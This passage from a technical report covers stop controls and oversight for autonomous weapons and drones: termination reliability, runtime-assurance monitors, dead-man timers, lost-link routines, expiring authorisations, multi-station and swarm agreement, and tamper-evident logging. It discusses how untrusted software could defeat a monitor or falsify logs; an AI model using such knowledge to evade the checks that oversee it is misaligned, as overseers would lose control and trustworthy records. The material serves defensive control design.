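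A reliability figure also depends on which parts of the system it covers. The 2011 FAA rule applied the 0.999 requirement separately to the termination system and to the command control system that sends the command. If each just met the requirement, both would work about 998 times in 1,000. Neither figure includes the chance that the officer notices the problem too late.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

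Qualification tests expose sample components to harsher conditions than engineers expect in flight. For a component that flies once, the Council's usual programme includes 24 temperature cycles over a range of at least −34°C to 71°C. The component must also survive three shocks in each direction along each of three axes, at twice the strongest shock predicted for the flight or a set minimum, whichever is higher. Other tests cover salt fog, dust, humidity, fungus and electromagnetic interference. Before testing begins, electronic units go through ten temperature cycles with the power on to expose manufacturing defects.

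When a vehicle has flown fewer than three times, engineers add 11°C to the predicted temperatures and further margins for vibration and shock. They have to measure vibration on at least three flights and use the data to revise the predictions if necessary. A component qualified for one vehicle does not automatically qualify for another, or for a different place on the same vehicle. If the manufacturer moves its production or stops it for more than three years, the component has to qualify again.

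Ranges can also adjust the requirements for a particular programme and grant waivers that significantly increase the risk. Some waivers last for the life of a system, although the range must review them before each flight. Someone assessing a claim that a drone "meets the range standard" should therefore ask for the adjusted requirements and the list of waivers.

All of this is good evidence that a stop control withstands faults and rough conditions, but much weaker evidence that it withstands an opponent. Engineers predict the worst environment, add a margin and test there, but an enemy can choose a signal they never tried. The same problem applies to radio interference, which the Council treats as coming from other equipment on the vehicle or from nearby transmitters. A 12-decibel margin allows for an unfavourable angle or a weak signal, but a jammer may be strong enough to overcome it.

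The draft European standard *Aerospace series*, on means to terminate the flight of uncrewed aircraft, covers the system's architecture, its descent, ways to soften the impact and the manufacturer's instructions. It explicitly excludes security, including IT security, though it acknowledges that security may be useful in operation. A drone could therefore pass every test in such a standard even if an intruder could forge commands on its link. Attack experiments are needed to find out whether intruders succeed in practice.

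The range standard gives more protection against the vehicle's own software than its environmental tests suggest. Separate power and a direct connection from receiver to final action leave that software few ways to block a stop, whatever the cause. The software could still mislead the officer, who receives data on the termination system through the vehicle's own telemetry. The Range Commanders Council asks ranges to review their independent tracking, video and other instruments for termination decisions. A radar track does not depend on data from the flight computer, but an army operating far from its own radars may have only the vehicle's telemetry.

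### Runtime assurance: a simple backup takes over

Ending a flight is a drastic response to a drone that has only strayed too close to a boundary. Runtime assurance aims to keep the vehicle operating. Its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller that is not fully trusted, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and an independent monitor that can switch between them.

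The complex controller, which flies the drone most of the time, might be a neural network, a program that learned to fly from examples and is too large to check case by case. Many times a second, the monitor compares the drone's position and speed with its limits. If the drone gets too close to a limit, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the backup flies a simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from the boundary. The complex controller can take over again once there is enough room. This design lets engineers make a strong claim that the drone will stay inside the boundary without proving anything about the neural network.

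That claim holds only if the monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still recover the drone. At every check, the monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if it establishes that the backup will still be able to keep the drone within its limits at the next check, whatever the complex controller does until then. If the drone starts in a recoverable position and the monitor applies this rule every time, the drone can never reach a position from which the backup would fail.

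A drone flying straight at a boundary at 50 metres per second needs about 255 metres to turn parallel to it in a level turn at 45 degrees of bank. This distance is the turning radius, which at that bank angle is the square of the speed divided by the acceleration of gravity, or 2,500 / 9.81. If the monitor and the start of the turn take 0.6 seconds together, the drone covers another 30 metres, and a possible position error of 10 metres brings the total to 295. If the monitor switches to the backup only 200 metres from the boundary, the drone will cross it even if the backup works perfectly. With a tailwind of 15 metres per second, the drone needs more than 400 metres.

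A wider margin makes recovery more certain but causes more unnecessary takeovers, and in a small operating area the backup might be flying much of the time. The calculation assumes that the wind stays within the predicted range, that the aircraft is undamaged and that its sensors are correct. If the controller might resist, the guarantee also requires that it cannot alter the monitor, the switch or the backup. If all four run on one computer, the guarantee also depends on whatever keeps their memory separate.

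The monitor's limits must be simple enough for a simple program to check. Limits on height, speed and position are easy to check, but a rule against attacking civilians is harder, because recognising a civilian requires much the same complex software that the monitor is meant to supervise. Runtime assurance can therefore confine a weapon to an area much more convincingly than it can correct the weapon's choice of target within that area.

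The US Air Force's F-16 fighter has an automatic ground collision avoidance system that works on a similar principle. It projects the aircraft's path over a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented, is treated as the untrusted controller. The system intervenes late because an earlier takeover would disrupt deliberate low flying. The crashes it has prevented are evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, but an unconscious pilot does not compete with the system for control.

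### Ground vehicles and boats

Stopping a ground vehicle with a wireless emergency stop is usually easier than terminating a flight, because the system can cut the motor and apply the brakes while leaving the vehicle intact. On a boat, it can cut the engine, but the hull keeps moving for a while. Neither action has to be irreversible, so an authorized person can restart the vehicle or boat after a false stop.

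Reversible stops are also much cheaper to test. A crew that tried the emergency stop thirty times a day could complete 2,995 trials on one vehicle in 100 days. Those trials would support the 0.999 figure for that vehicle, on that terrain and at that distance from the transmitter. They would not show that the stop works on a wet slope with worn brakes, or behind a hill that blocks the signal, so the crew would need to spread the trials across the conditions they expect.

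## Controls that act when contact is lost, and shared backup control

On a test range, the safety officer can send commands to the vehicle because the range runs the transmitters and has planned for the limits of their coverage. A weapon in combat may lose contact by flying behind a hill or into a jammed area, so its designers have to decide before launch what it will do if that happens. They also have to decide who takes over if the control station fails, and how many people must agree before a stop order takes effect.

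### How a dead-man timer works

A dead-man timer restarts its countdown at each genuine heartbeat and triggers a preset action if it reaches zero. The receiver has to verify every heartbeat cryptographically. Each heartbeat also needs a new number or time stamp so that an enemy can't keep the weapon running by replaying an old one.

*DesCert* (2022), on designing drones for certification, gives the example of a drone that flies to a rally point after three seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. The crew chooses the rally point before the flight. The drone circles there and has five seconds to re-establish a steady connection. If it fails, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission. The software also counts losses of contact, and at the third it sends the drone home because the link is unreliable. Without that count, a link that kept failing and recovering could send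 the drone back and forth between its task and the rally point.

Two timers with the same setting can allow different lengths of time without contact. The standards body ASTM starts its "link timeout" when the system confirms that the link is lost. In the FAA's *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), a committee on large drones in controlled airspace instead assumed a timer that starts at the last successful contact. If a drone takes three seconds to confirm a loss, a ten-second timeout under ASTM's definition allows 13 seconds without contact.

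A link can also fail without going silent. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces the standard for drone control links from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Under that standard, a link is interrupted when it is unavailable, too slow or corrupting data. If the interruption lasts longer than a set "decision time", the aircraft is in the lost-link state. This is a better test for a stop control than counting heartbeats alone, because heartbeats might still get through a congested link that delivers a stop command ten seconds late.

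The FAA committee recommended a separate decision time for each phase of flight. A drone cruising at high altitude could wait much longer than one near an airport. A weapon could likewise have a long timeout on the way to its search area and a short one once it can attack.

The vehicle's behaviour while the timer runs also matters. According to Skydio's *Lost Link Procedures* (2024), the X10 drone hovers during the timeout if a pilot was flying it manually. If it was carrying out an automated task, it continues until the timeout expires, then begins its preset return. This is sensible for a drone filming a bridge, because a brief dropout does not ruin the job. An autonomous weapon's task would be the attack, so a 30-second timeout would allow 30 more seconds of searching and striking. Designers can avoid this by blocking new attacks after the first few missed heartbeats and changing the flight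 path only later.

### What the vehicle does when the timer runs out

The right action when contact is lost depends on which of the drone's systems still work. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes a drone that hovers during a temporary loss of communication. If the loss is permanent but the drone can still navigate, it returns to base. If it has lost its position but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing by itself. If it can neither fly on nor land safely, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. Each step needs less working equipment than the one before, but gives less choice over where the drone comes down.

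| Action | What must still work | What it assumes about the surroundings | Drawback on an armed vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Navigation along the planned route | Other aircraft can keep clear | The attack may continue as well |
| Loiter | Navigation, and enough fuel | The holding point is free of traffic, and the link may recover there | An armed aircraft stays in the air, within the enemy's reach |
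| Return | Navigation all the way back | The route is clear and the launch site is still safe | It can lead the enemy to the launch crew |
| Land | Flight control and a measurement of height | The ground below is clear | Whoever holds that ground gets the weapon |
| Terminate | Only the termination equipment | Nobody is underneath | A live warhead may lie in the wreckage |

A drone that returns "home" after losing contact often flies to a stored position, which may not be safe. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019), a survey of a drone communication protocol, describes the "return to launch" mode as a flight back to the point of take-off. A drone that took off from a ship would return to open water if the ship had moved. Autopilots can use the same mode when a drone runs low on battery or crosses its permitted boundary, so an error in the return routine can weaken several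 safeguards at once.

Losing satellite navigation requires a different response. The drone in *DesCert* waits up to five seconds for the signal to return. It then flies to the last waypoint it completed, using only its inertial sensors, whose position estimate drifts, and lands there. Its designers preferred that waypoint to the rally point because the quality of satellite reception at the rally point is unknown. But a jammer can block the control link and satellite navigation together, and the routines for the two failures would then send the drone to different places. Designers need to decide which routine takes priority and test it with both signals missing.

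Air traffic controllers care most about predictability. The FAA committee recommended adding "contingency hold points" to flight charts, where drones that lose their link would circle away from other traffic. In live Department of Defense tests with only a few aircraft, these points were useful and fairly easy to manage. Initial walk-throughs at an FAA technical centre suggested there could be problems near airports if several drones had to hold at once. A jammer could cause this by cutting the links of every drone in the area at about the same moment.

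Air traffic controllers also work more slowly than a dead-man timer. After a simulation, FAA researchers suggested that controllers be told of a lost link within two minutes, and that the drone not turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. At 30 metres per second, the drone would fly straight for more than seven kilometres in those four minutes. This helps keep other aircraft safe, but if the drone is armed and heading for a town, an abrupt turn may be much better.

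A similar conflict affects what the crew disclose. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an unofficial copy of the FAA's instructions to controllers, a lost-link procedure should include the route, altitudes, orbit points and preplanned places to end the flight. In wartime, an enemy who obtained that list would know where to wait for the drone.

Even the civil rules are unsettled. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that the standards organisation RTCA had published lost-link procedures for civil drones, but the FAA still had to consider them before they could become official guidance. The international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) reports in *RPASP* that an ICAO commission recommended postponing the rules for international operations with remotely piloted aircraft until November 2030.

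### The cost of waiting longer

The following figures are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements from a real link. Suppose a weapon expects one heartbeat a second and radio noise wipes out one in five at random. A false stop happens when *n* heartbeats in a row go missing although the operator is still sending them. The chance that *n* particular heartbeats all fail is 0.2ⁿ. A new run of misses can start only after a heartbeat that got through, which has a probability of 0.8. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, the expected number of false stops is therefore about

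3,600 × 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ

If this number is *m*, the chance of at least one false stop in the hour is about 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

| Misses before the weapon stops | Expected false stops per hour | Chance of at least one in an hour | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | About 60% | 150 m |
| 7 | 0.037 | About 3.6% | 210 m |
| 10 | 0.0003 | About 0.03% | 300 m |

Waiting for ten misses instead of five makes a false stop in a given hour about 2,000 times less likely, but the weapon travels another 150 metres without control. The distance it needs to turn or brake is additional. The acceptable rate of false stops also depends on the size of the force. If 100 such weapons each operate for ten hours, the chance of at least one false stop is about one in four, even at ten misses.

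These figures hold only if each heartbeat fails independently, but a hill blocks many in a row. A vehicle that spends twelve minutes of every hour behind a ridge also loses one heartbeat in five, but it will trip all three timers in the table. Designers therefore need to measure how long losses of contact last on real terrain, since the average loss rate is a poor predictor of false stops.

### Jamming hands the stop to the enemy

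An enemy can jam the link for as long as it likes. With the ten-miss timer, ten seconds of effective jamming raises the chance of a false stop from 0.03 per cent to near certainty. A one-minute timeout would let the weapon travel 1.8 kilometres without control, and the enemy could still force a stop by leaving the jammer on.

Designers can reduce what the enemy gains from jamming. A second link on another frequency or through a satellite forces the enemy to block both links. The weapon can also respond in stages, for example by starting no new attacks after five seconds of silence, leaving the area after a minute, and ending the flight only if it is about to run out of fuel or cross a boundary. If it regains contact during the early stages, it can resume its mission. Jamming still protects the enemy from attack for as long as it works.

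A commander who doesn't want a weapon to stop when it loses contact can let it continue within preset limits, but then cutting contact will no longer stop it. Armies want autonomy partly because it works without a link, as the war in Ukraine has shown, so the forces with the most use for an autonomous weapon also have the strongest reason to switch off its dead-man control.

A certificate under NATO's airworthiness standard for large military drones, *STANAG 4671*, is evidence about faults but gives little assurance against jamming. In the first edition, emergency recovery can include an automatic flight to an unpopulated landing area. But NATO excluded the security of the command link against "willful interference", the security of the control station, and the release of weapons. It expected national authorities to deal with these separately. It also excluded flights whose course the crew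 cannot predict, which could rule out a weapon that chooses its own search path. A catalogue entry at GlobalSpec, a supplier of standards, shows that the successor text also excludes link security.

### Permission that runs out

An expiring authorisation is a signed message that specifies the weapon, the area, the kinds of target, and the start and end times. The weapon checks the signature with a public key, which cannot create signatures, so an enemy who extracted the key from a captured weapon could not use it to write new authorisations. The weapon can operate without contact within the specified limits, but it locks when the authorisation expires. Operators can keep it going by sending a new authorisation before then, or withdraw their consent by sending nothing.

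If the control station sends a new permission every two minutes, each valid for ten minutes, the weapon can miss four in a row without losing its authority. An enemy would then have to block the link for at least eight minutes to cause a false stop. But if the commander wants to stop the weapon and cannot reach it, the weapon may keep its authority for up to ten minutes. At 30 metres per second it could fly 18 kilometres in that time, so the permission also needs a limit on area.

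The scheme depends on a clock that the weapon's main software can't change, because software that could set the clock back could extend its own permission. If the clock relies on satellite signals, an enemy who fakes them may be able to lengthen or shorten the permission. A separate quartz clock that only counts upwards avoids both problems. With an error of 20 parts per million, it would drift by less than two seconds a day. After a power cut, the weapon should treat its permission as expired, because the clock cannot show how long it was off.

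Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system of this kind for military use. They have a commercial interest in the design and have not tested it in the field. Before launch, operators would load limits on area, time and target types onto dedicated hardware, which would check each action against those limits. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone flies in mountains where its link is likely to drop. The hardware checks every manoeuvre against four rules, with or without a connection, and blocks any that break them.

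A commander can cancel the mission early, but the order takes effect only when the drone receives it. Until then, a drone that is out of contact keeps its authority until it reaches the preset limits. Blycha and colleagues describe the cancellation as a hardware stop, but a drone blocked from further action under the plan is still in the air. The designers would need to pair the expiring permission with a lost-link routine that brings the drone down somewhere safe.

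### Several control stations

A backup station is useful only if control can pass to it without a gap. Under the ICAO standard reproduced by the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji, a handover may begin only if the receiving station can confirm that its link to the aircraft is good enough. Before the handover, the crew must also report how well the existing link is working. On a weapon with a dead-man timer, the new station should start sending heartbeats before the old one stops, or the handover could cause a false stop.

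If a missile destroys the main station, nobody is left to hand over control, so the backup has to treat silence as a sign that the main station is gone. But if only the cable between the two stations has failed, both are still working and may send conflicting orders. A lease can prevent this. The main station holds control for, say, 30 seconds at a time, and the weapon ignores steering commands from the backup until the lease runs out. If the main station is lost, the weapon may fly for up to 30 seconds without anyone steering it. It should accept stop orders from the backup even during the lease.

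The simplest rule for conflicting orders is that "stop" overrides "continue", regardless of which station sent it or which order arrived first. If the weapon followed the most recently received order, a delayed "continue" could cancel a stop. Time stamps help the receiver put orders in sequence, and ICAO requires them to use Coordinated Universal Time. A station with a wrong clock could still cause its orders to be put out of sequence. After a stop, the weapon should need a new authorisation before it can resume.

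If a heartbeat from any one of three stations keeps the weapon running, the force can lose two stations without causing a false stop, but an enemy who captures one station can also keep the weapon running. ICAO notes that a crew may need to end the link deliberately to make a flight safer. On a weapon with a dead-man control, an operator whose stop command has no effect can switch off the transmitter as a last resort, but this works only if every other station also stops transmitting.

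### How many stations must agree

Under k-of-n authorisation, a command takes effect only if at least *k* of the *n* key holders agree. Suppose a weapon has three control stations. Each has a 0.9 probability of being able to reach the weapon and a 0.01 probability of having been captured by the enemy. These numbers are again illustrative.

| Rule for a stop | A genuine stop gets through | A hostile stop is possible |
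|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% | 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% | 0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 ≈ 0.03% |
| All 3 | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.01³ = 0.0001% |

Requiring a second station to agree makes a hostile stop about 100 times less likely, but genuine stops fail 28 times in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. It also delays the stop. If the second crew need 20 seconds to understand the situation and agree, a weapon moving at 30 metres per second travels another 600 metres in that time.

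Whether one station should be able to order a stop alone depends on what the stop does. If it sends a loitering munition home, a false stop wastes one mission but a missed stop may kill people, so any one station should be able to order it. If it shuts down a ship's missile defence, a stop ordered by an enemy could be deadly, so requiring a second signature may be worth the delay.

These figures assume that the stations fail independently and that the enemy captures them independently. But a jammer close to the weapon could block all three at once. If that happens one time in 20 and the figures hold otherwise, 94.9 per cent of genuine stop commands get through under the one-station rule and 92.3 per cent under the two-station rule. The jammer then causes most of the failures under either rule. Stations that rent capacity from the same satellite company could also fail together.

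Shared software can undermine the protection against hostile stops in the same way. If an intruder has a one-in-200 chance of finding a flaw that opens all three stations, that flaw alone makes a hostile stop possible in 0.5 per cent of cases, about 17 times the table's figure for two stations. Giving each station its own software, crew and radio route would make the independence assumption more believable, but it would also cost more.

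The argument for requiring several signatures is stronger when the signatures give a weapon permission to act. Blycha and colleagues propose that certain kinds of attack should need approval from several designated officers. Each officer's system would contribute part of a digital credential, which would work only once enough parts were combined, so one compromised component could not authorise force.

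Renewing an expiring authorisation is also a form of permission. A designer could let any one station stop the weapon but require two to renew its authorisation. An enemy who captured one station could then cause a false stop but could not keep the weapon running. Requiring two stations would raise the renewal failure rate from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, so each authorisation would have to last long enough to allow for a few failed renewals.

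Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, are the best-known historical example of withholding permission. They prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code, so they keep a stored weapon safe without radio contact. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, when it kept many nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries and worried about unauthorised use.

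A permissive action link cannot call back a nuclear missile once a crew has unlocked and launched it. A stop control, by contrast, has to work on a weapon that already has permission and may be out of contact. The history of permissive action links therefore supports withholding authority from a weapon until people decide to use it, but it is not evidence that people can withdraw that authority afterwards. An authorisation that expires covers part of this gap because the weapon locks again by itself.

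### Stop orders in a swarm

An operator may be in direct contact with only a few members of a swarm. Each member that receives a stop order can verify it, repeat it to its neighbours and ignore further copies. If each relay takes half a second and the farthest member is eight relays away, the order reaches it after four seconds. A member flying at 30 metres per second travels 120 metres in that time.

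An order is more likely to reach a member of the swarm if it can travel by several routes. Suppose each transmission independently fails one time in five, and a member can receive the order from three neighbours. All three transmissions fail in 0.8 per cent of cases. If one neighbour is faulty and never relays the order, this rises to 4 per cent. Repeating the order lowers both figures, but it doesn't help if part of the swarm has flown out of radio range.

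The operator's digital signature prevents a hostile member from forging or altering an order. The private key stays with the operator, so the enemy can't get it by capturing a member. A hostile member can still ignore an order, fail to pass it on, delay it, or crowd the radio channel with useless messages.

Letting members start a stop on their own is riskier. If any one of 100 members could halt the whole swarm, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of having been captured, the enemy could stop the swarm in about 63 per cent of cases. Requiring four members to agree would reduce this to under 2 per cent, but a member that detected a real danger would then need three others to agree before the swarm stopped.

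Voting is also vulnerable because a hostile member can send different votes to different neighbours. Computer scientists call reaching a common decision despite such members "Byzantine agreement". The name comes from a 1982 paper in which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

Three members cannot solve the problem if one is a traitor and messages are unsigned. Suppose member A sends "stop" to B, but C tells B that A's order was "continue". Either C is lying about A's order, or A sent each of them a different order. B receives the same two messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which member is the traitor. With a fourth member, B can compare one more report and take the majority.

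In general, unsigned agreement needs more than three times as many members as traitors:

*n* > 3*t*

A swarm of ten can tolerate three traitors, and a swarm of 31 can tolerate ten. An enemy who can add fake members to the swarm may exceed the limit without capturing any real ones, so members need a reliable list of who belongs. Signatures remove the need for more than three times as many members as traitors, because one member can no longer misreport what another signed. The proof also assumes that messages between loyal members arrive and that members can detect a missing message within a known time. Jamming breaks this assumption even when messages are signed.

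A simple stop order from the operator does not require the members to agree first. Each member can stop as soon as it has verified the order's signature, and a partial stop is usually better than waiting for all of them to agree. Agreement matters more when members have to coordinate the stop, for example by landing in different places to avoid colliding.

Blycha and colleagues would derive each swarm member's permission from that of the system directing the swarm, and make it no broader. Cancelling the directing system's permission would also invalidate the members' permissions, without separate instructions for each. But a member can't act on a cancellation until it receives it. If a cancellation reaches only 45 members of a 50-strong swarm and every member holds a ten-minute permission, the other five may continue attacking for up to ten minutes.

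## Health telemetry and tamper-resistant logs

Suppose operators send a stop order to a swarm of 50 drones and five keep attacking. Those five may never have received the order, their stop controls may have failed, or their software may have continued the attack despite the order. These failures look the same from the ground. Investigators can tell them apart only if each drone recorded what it received and what happened next, the record survived the flight, and the suspect software could not have altered it.

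### What to record

| Record | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs, such as camera frames, radar returns and position | What was in front of the weapon, and whether a sensor was faulty or deceived |
| Versions of the software, the trained model and the mission file | Which program made the decision, so that engineers can rerun it on the same inputs |
| Target candidates, including rejected ones, with a confidence score for each | Why the weapon attacked one object and not another |
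| Operator orders, with the times of sending and arrival | Whether a person approved the attack or tried to stop it |
| Link state, including signal strength, missed heartbeats and time left on the countdown | Whether a stop order could have arrived |
| Stop control, including its power supply, self-tests, arming state and last accepted command | Whether the control worked |

A receiver can accept a stop command while a stuck relay keeps the motor running, so the log should include a separate measurement of the result, such as the motor current. Readers of the log should treat a confidence score of 0.93 as a 93 per cent chance that the object is a real target only if tests of that software version support it.

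Live health telemetry has to be a small selection from the full log, which fits easily on a memory card but takes too much bandwidth to transmit. At ten records a second and 2 kilobytes each, everything except the video comes to 72 megabytes an hour, and sending it by radio would take a continuous 160 kilobits a second. Compressed video at 5 megabits a second adds 2.25 gigabytes an hour.

Software on the vehicle can help make that selection. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors that read status data from other components and warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that the evidence that the monitors were safe to fly included a mathematical proof that their code was correct and randomised tests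 of the time and memory they used. The proof does not cover the data the monitors read, so a monitor will accept a false status from a navigation unit.

### A recorder that takes no commands

The simplest way to keep a recorder independent of the main computer is to have it tap the data lines between the sensors, computers and radios. The recorder copies everything sent on those lines and has no input through which the main computer could pause it, erase it or change its clock. Compromised software could still put false messages on the lines, but it could not prevent the recorder from copying the original camera frames or the stop command as it left the receiver.

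The recorder should also have its own power supply, because the main supply often fails just when investigators most need a record. On newer airliners, a separate supply keeps the cockpit voice recorder running for about ten minutes after the aircraft loses power. A loitering munition would need only enough stored charge to write its last few entries.

Target candidates and confidence scores exist inside the main computer, so a recorder that taps the data lines can copy them only if the targeting software sends them out. That software may be what is under investigation. Engineers can check the reported candidates and scores by running the recorded software version on the recorded camera frames. If the rerun produces very different scores, either the original report was false or the recording is incomplete.

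If a small drone has no room for a separate recorder, its designers can run the recorder in a protected part of the main processor, as *Privadome* (2022) did with the audit logger of a delivery drone. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, used a similar separation to protect a program that checks commands before they reach the autopilot. They tested it in emulation and judged the overhead acceptable. Sharing a processor saves weight, but the recorder then depends on the same chip and power supply as the drone's other software, so a fault in either can stop them all.

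Tests run on a single computer can overstate the relative overhead of checking messages. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) measured the delay added by checking messages to two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, during a simulated mission with 100 waypoints. The added delay was small, but it was large relative to the messages' travel time, which was under 30 microseconds because they never left the computer. Messages typically take 2 to 5 milliseconds on a real link, so the same checks would add a much smaller share.

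### Aircraft recorders and the ethical black box

Crash-protected aircraft recorders are the obvious model. Their makers test the memory unit against an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in flames at 1,100°C. The protection's weight is a problem for a drone weighing a few kilograms, and the memory unit would not reliably survive a warhead exploding beside it.

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", the equivalent of a flight recorder for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records a robot's control decisions as well as its sensor and actuator data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that the recorder should also store the internal states of any component that applies ethical rules,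 so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong choice. In a weapon, that component might be the program that checks a proposed attack against a list of protected sites.

The recorder also needs a limit on how much it keeps. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that a flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, with new records overwriting the oldest. A munition that flies for half an hour can keep everything, but a boat on patrol for two weeks cannot, and its records of an incident on the first day might be gone by the time it returns. The boat's recorder should prevent records from around the time of any engagement or stop command from being overwritten. It should also reserve space for each source, because a faulty component that floods the data line could otherwise overwrite records from the others.

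In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested the investigation process with volunteers. One wore the exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports the upper body, in a staged accident. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data. After a strike by an autonomous weapon, investigators would have fewer accounts to compare, because the people who saw it may be dead or on the other side of a front line.

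The engineering association IEEE has a broader standard, IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, so a buyer can specify a level in a contract.

Military requirements are less specific, and neither the US directive nor the December UN draft calls for a recorder. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that could apply more widely. A weapon scores zero for audit if no log of its individual actions survives, and full marks if the log survives and a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review it. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, scores 0.30. The scores rely on public reporting and are only illustrative. Audit counts for a tenth of the overall rating, and the ability to override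 the weapon counts for three tenths.

### Chaining the entries together

A rugged box protects a log from fire and water, but someone with access to the box's memory could still edit the entries. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Changing one character of the data produces a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same digest.

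Each entry's digest covers both its own content and the digest of the entry before it:

Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so designers give it a fixed starting value. The chain below uses invented four-character digests for readability.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00, stop control armed | 0000 | 7c1e |
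| 2 | 10:00:04, stop order received | 7c1e | b92a |
| 3 | 10:00:09, weapon attacks target | b92a | 40d7 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "no order received". A checking program, such as the one in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first mismatch. The altered entry produces the digest e35f, which differs from the stored b92a. The forger could replace the stored digest too, but it would then differ from the b92a that entry 3 contains as its previous digest. *enclawed* (2026) describes a similar log for AI assistants, in which this comparison detects an edited record.

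A patient forger would also recalculate entry 3. The chain would then be consistent, but its last digest would have changed from 40d7 to, say, 1b86. Only someone who had stored 40d7 elsewhere could detect the forgery.

An ordinary fault can also break a chain. If the navigation program and the radio receiver write entries at the same time, both entries may use the same previous digest, and the log will look tampered with. *enclawed* avoids this by queuing all writes. In a weapon with several computers, only the recorder should add to the chain.

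### Keys that the recorder erases

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in 1999 how to protect old entries even after an intruder takes over the machine. The recorder starts with a secret key, K₁, and investigators keep a copy in a safe place. For each entry it calculates a tag, a kind of digest that nobody can produce without the key. It then derives the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key:

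Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

An intruder who takes over just before entry 500 finds the key K₅₀₀ but cannot reverse the hash function to get K₄₉₉, so they cannot change any of the first 499 entries undetected. Investigators can recalculate every key from K₁ and check every tag.

Old keys must actually be erased from storage. Flash memory often writes new data to a different location and leaves the old copy in place for a while, so a recorder that stores its keys in flash may still hold keys it appears to have deleted. The copy of K₁ is also sensitive, because anyone who holds it can forge the whole log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that evolving keys need careful management and allow only sequential checking, which is slow if an investigator wants to check a single entry in a long log.

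### Proving one entry among a million

In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed the problem of sequential checking with the history tree. The recorder calculates a digest for each entry, then repeatedly hashes neighbouring digests together in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry in the log.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to a log of eight, the recorder supplies the digest of entry 4, the combined digest of entries 1 and 2, and the combined digest of entries 5 to 8. The investigator hashes entry 3, combines it with these digests one after another and compares the result with the root. Doubling the log adds only one more digest to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries, which is 2²⁰, therefore needs 20 digests:

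20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A slow radio link running at 9,600 bits per second can send those 640 bytes in about half a second. A drone could prove in flight that it had logged a particular stop order, without sending the rest of the log.

A history tree can also prove that a log has only grown. If the ground station stored the root at 10:00, the recorder can use another short proof to show that the log behind the 10:10 root still contains all the earlier entries unchanged. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes how the same kind of tree later came to protect public records of website certificates, so the method has worked at a far larger scale than any weapon would need.

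### What a sound log can still get wrong

Tamper-resistant logging techniques protect entries after the recorder has written them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that a hash chain protects entries written before a compromise. Afterward, an intruder can feed the recorder false data, and the log will preserve the false entries intact.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) offers a partial remedy. Its method provides cryptographic proof that the approved code produced a given sensor reading. Earlier versions had to run that code without interruption, which is impractical on a flight computer that must adjust the motors many times a second. In the new design, other tasks can interrupt the code but cannot change the memory it is using without detection. The proof also records where each interruption occurred and how long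 it lasted. A prototype ran alongside an unmodified real-time operating system on an ordinary small processor, and its developers describe the overhead as relatively small.

A proof that approved code processed the sensor data covers only what happens after the sensor turns a measurement into digital data. If an enemy paints a decoy to look like a tank or broadcasts false satellite signals, the code will process the misleading data correctly and produce a valid proof. Comparing sources can help investigators detect such deception. For example, a satellite position that jumps two kilometres while the inertial sensors record steady flight is suspicious, but investigators can notice this only if the log contains both.

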